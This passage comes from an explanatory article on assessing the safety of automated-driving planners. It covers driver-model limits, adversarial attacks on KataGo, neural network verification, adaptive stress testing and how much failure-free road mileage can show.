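The formula is right, the program applied it correctly, and the driver ahead never braked harder than the assumed limit. The collision happens because the model does not include drivers who leave the lane and reveal an obstacle. This is ordinary enough to be one of the three situations listed in Regulation No. 157.

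The designer could have the model allow for a stationary obstacle appearing right where the car ahead is, but the automated car would then have to keep its full stopping distance, which is 77.8 m with these parameters. That is more than twice the original gap and impractical in dense traffic. Every model has to exclude some possibilities for this reason, and the proof can't show whether the designer excluded the right ones.

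### Why adding search does not verify a network

A tree search can correct a network's mistakes, as it did for the lorry at the motorway exit, but it relies on the same network for its priors and value estimates. If the network badly overrates some kind of scene, the search will favour actions that lead to it unless it simulates far enough ahead to include the consequences.

Go programs show how serious such a blind spot can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. Their program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than any human.

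The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by leading it into a kind of position that KataGo's network evaluates incorrectly. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost a large group of stones.

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, a search that takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust but can't make it fully robust on its own.

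KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to the training data. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained networks. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo now used much more search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: later versions of KataGo with more of this training, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a network with a different architecture. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. After the nine rounds, a new adversary won 81% of its games against a defender using 512 visits per move, and training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation spent on the defender. Most of the reliable attacks exploited variants of the original weakness, which human players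 easily learn to avoid.

These results carry over to traffic only in part. The adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network. Ordinary drivers don't look for a planner's weaknesses. They also want to avoid collisions, so they will often brake or swerve to make up for the planner's mistakes. A weakness that an adversary exploits in nearly every game might appear in traffic only once in a million miles.

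But a fleet that drives a million miles a day would encounter such a weakness about once a day, and every car with the same software would share it. Some people might also exploit an automated car deliberately, for instance by cutting in because it always gives way. KataGo's search used the exact rules of the game, an advantage that no driving planner has. The Go results are therefore good evidence that combining search with a network that performs excellently on average does not guarantee good performance in the worst cases.

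*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two published learned planners in simulated scenes where another car brakes to provoke a collision. In one group of scenes, a planner had to avoid the collision by braking once the attack was visible. Flow Planner failed 58% of the time in these scenes, compared with 9% in the original scenes, and Diffusion Planner failed 15% of the time, compared with 2%. Every failure in the attacked scenes was a collision with the braking car that was the planner's fault. A driver who brakes hard for a dog could unintentionally create much the same situation.

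### What network verifiers can prove

A test covers one input, whereas a verifier tries to cover every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the problem as

$$\forall x\in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

Here f is the network, X is the set of permitted inputs and ψ is the property that the output must have. The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

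Take a toy network that calculates a braking command from one input x between −1 and 1:

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

The command must never exceed 1.5. It is the sum of two terms, each between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation shows only that it is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. In each half, one term is always 0 and the other is at most 1, so the command never exceeds 1. This proves the limit for every input in the range, which testing can't do because there are infinitely many.

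Each max(0, x) unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce about a billion. Modern verifiers reduce this number by calculating tighter, linear bounds for whole layers and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), these verifiers also process many cases in parallel on graphics processors, which lets them handle large networks.

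Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 entries, with α,β-CROWN in first place. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored nothing if they ran out of time. The benchmarks included small networks for aircraft collision avoidance and the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights.

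Such a proof establishes less than one might expect from the number of weights in the network. The property most often proved is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of one particular input. For example, a proof could show that small changes to one photograph of a pedestrian don't affect the result, but not that the network recognizes pedestrians in general, because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain one.

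The proof may also apply to a slightly different network from the one in the car, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues point out that an input very close to the limit of a property can count as a violation on one system and not on another. They fixed the software version to make the competition's results reproducible, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity.

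For a driving policy, the more important question is what happens when the network controls the vehicle for several seconds. The competition covers single outputs, which researchers call open-loop verification. In closed-loop verification, the network's output changes the vehicle's state, which becomes its next input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the example of a network that has to keep a car at a safe distance over some period. Akinwande and colleagues write each step as

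$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\left(F(x_t)+B\,u(x_t)+\varepsilon_t\right)\delta$$

where x is the state, F its motion without control, u the network's output, B the effect of that output, ε a disturbance within fixed limits and δ the length of a step. The verifier has to show that no starting state and no permitted disturbance ever leads to an unsafe state. Other drivers have to be part of F or ε, so even a complete proof about the network would depend on a driver model.

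Small inaccuracies also compound. If each step enlarged the calculated set of possible states by 5% more than necessary, the set would be about 50 times too large after 80 steps, which is 8 s at ten decisions per second. It would then almost certainly include a collision, even if none could happen. Akinwande and colleagues find that methods that calculate step by step lose too much precision, while methods that encode the whole problem exactly don't scale to large networks. They propose a method that refines the bounds on the vehicle's motion and on the network together, and report significant improvements. Even so, they judge that the best existing solvers can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of autonomous vehicles.

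Some researchers avoid the long calculation by training a certificate along with the controller. The certificate is a second function that assigns each state a number, for example negative for safe states and positive for unsafe ones. If the verifier proves that no single step leads from a state with a negative number to one with a positive number, the system stays safe indefinitely. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using the competition's winning tool for such proofs.

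Certificates can also make it faster to verify a group of vehicles again after a change. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025), researchers added vehicles to a platoon, a line of automated and human-driven vehicles following one another. Reusing the existing controllers cut the verification time from 236 to 61 s. But following in a line is much simpler than city driving.

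The language for stating properties has been another limitation. The competition's older format couldn't express properties that involve running the same network several times, as closed-loop driving does. A new version, released in 2026, can describe more than one network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scale and the limited range of properties as challenges for network verification. For reinforcement learning, it adds the difficulty of producing a correct and useful model of the environment.

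### Searching for likely failures

When engineers cannot produce a proof, they can use the same search methods to look for failures. In adaptive stress testing, the search controls the movements of pedestrians and other drivers and the sensor errors, instead of the car. It looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure, because some collision is almost always possible. As Lee and colleagues note, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no planner could prevent that crash.

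Many simulators don't give access to their internal state, so Lee and colleagues adapted Monte Carlo tree search to work without it. Each action in their tree is a seed for the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same scene, so the list of seeds can represent the state. They used the method to find likely near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system.

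Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their reward has three cases:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{collision}\\ -\ln(1+M) & \text{any other step}\\ -10{,}000-1{,}000\,d & \text{time runs out without a collision}\end{cases}$$

M measures how far the behaviour in that step is from the average, in standard deviations, and d is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. Average behaviour has no penalty, a deviation of 2 has a penalty of 1.1 and a deviation of 10 has a penalty of 2.4. The collision that requires the least unusual behaviour therefore scores best. Until the search finds a collision, the distance term guides it by rewarding near misses.

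The car followed a version of the IDM that treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and ignored anyone still on the pavement. In one of three scenes, the search found that the car would hit a pedestrian who kept walking. That result is useful because the designer can fix the problem by making the car respond to people approaching the kerb. In the other two scenes, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian. They suggest searching only for collisions that are the car's fault, which requires a formal definition of fault such as the one RSS is meant to provide.

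Koren and colleagues also compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulation steps in two of the three scenes, but 43% as many in the scene with the useful result, so their claim that it needed less than 1% is wrong for that scene. The figures for tree search are 100 times the average for one run, to allow for repeated searches, so a single tree search took fewer steps than reinforcement learning in that scene.

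Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable crashes and to rediscover the same kinds of failure. They found a wider variety of failures when they added knowledge about driving to the search. According to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), later researchers have used stress testing on driving policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, on ships and on planners built from language models.

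If a stress test finds no failure, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed a failure. The crossing scenes needed 100 time steps, which would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible sequences with only three choices per step. Even in the hardest of the three scenes, a single tree search by Koren and colleagues took only about 16 million simulation steps on average to find a collision. Tree search is certain to find the most likely failure only as the number of iterations approaches infinity. It also can't find a failure that depends on something missing from the simulator, such as a cyclist in a simulation that contains only pedestrians.

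### What failure-free miles can show

Road tests include real drivers and real sensors, so they test all five claims together. Their weakness is that serious failures are rare. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

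$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

TreeIRL drove 268 miles without a takeover behind another vehicle, so the limit mentioned earlier is 3/268, or about one failure every 90 miles. A planner that failed that often would still complete the test without a failure one time in 20.

To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million miles, a car would have to drive 3 million miles without a failure. If one failure occurred, the required distance would rise to about 4.7 million miles. For a rate of one in 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate of road deaths in the United States, the car would have to drive 300 million miles without a failure. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take almost 14 years to drive that far.

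Those miles are good evidence only if the software and the conditions stay the same. Test miles on sunny days in Las Vegas are weak evidence about snow, and a software update may introduce new failures. Lee and colleagues developed differential stress testing, which runs the old and new versions in parallel and searches for scenes in which only the new one fails. It can find new failures but, like any stress test, can't prove that there are none. Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible to validate automated driving by mileage alone.

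*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that a planner failed at a rate of 0.846 per 10,000 over 130,000 simulations, which corresponds to 11 failures. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.5 per 10,000. Measuring the rate this precisely on the road would be very expensive. But the planner was prepared for these tests with examples of failures between simulated vehicles that follow the IDM. More simulations would narrow the interval but would not show how often the planner would fail among human drivers.
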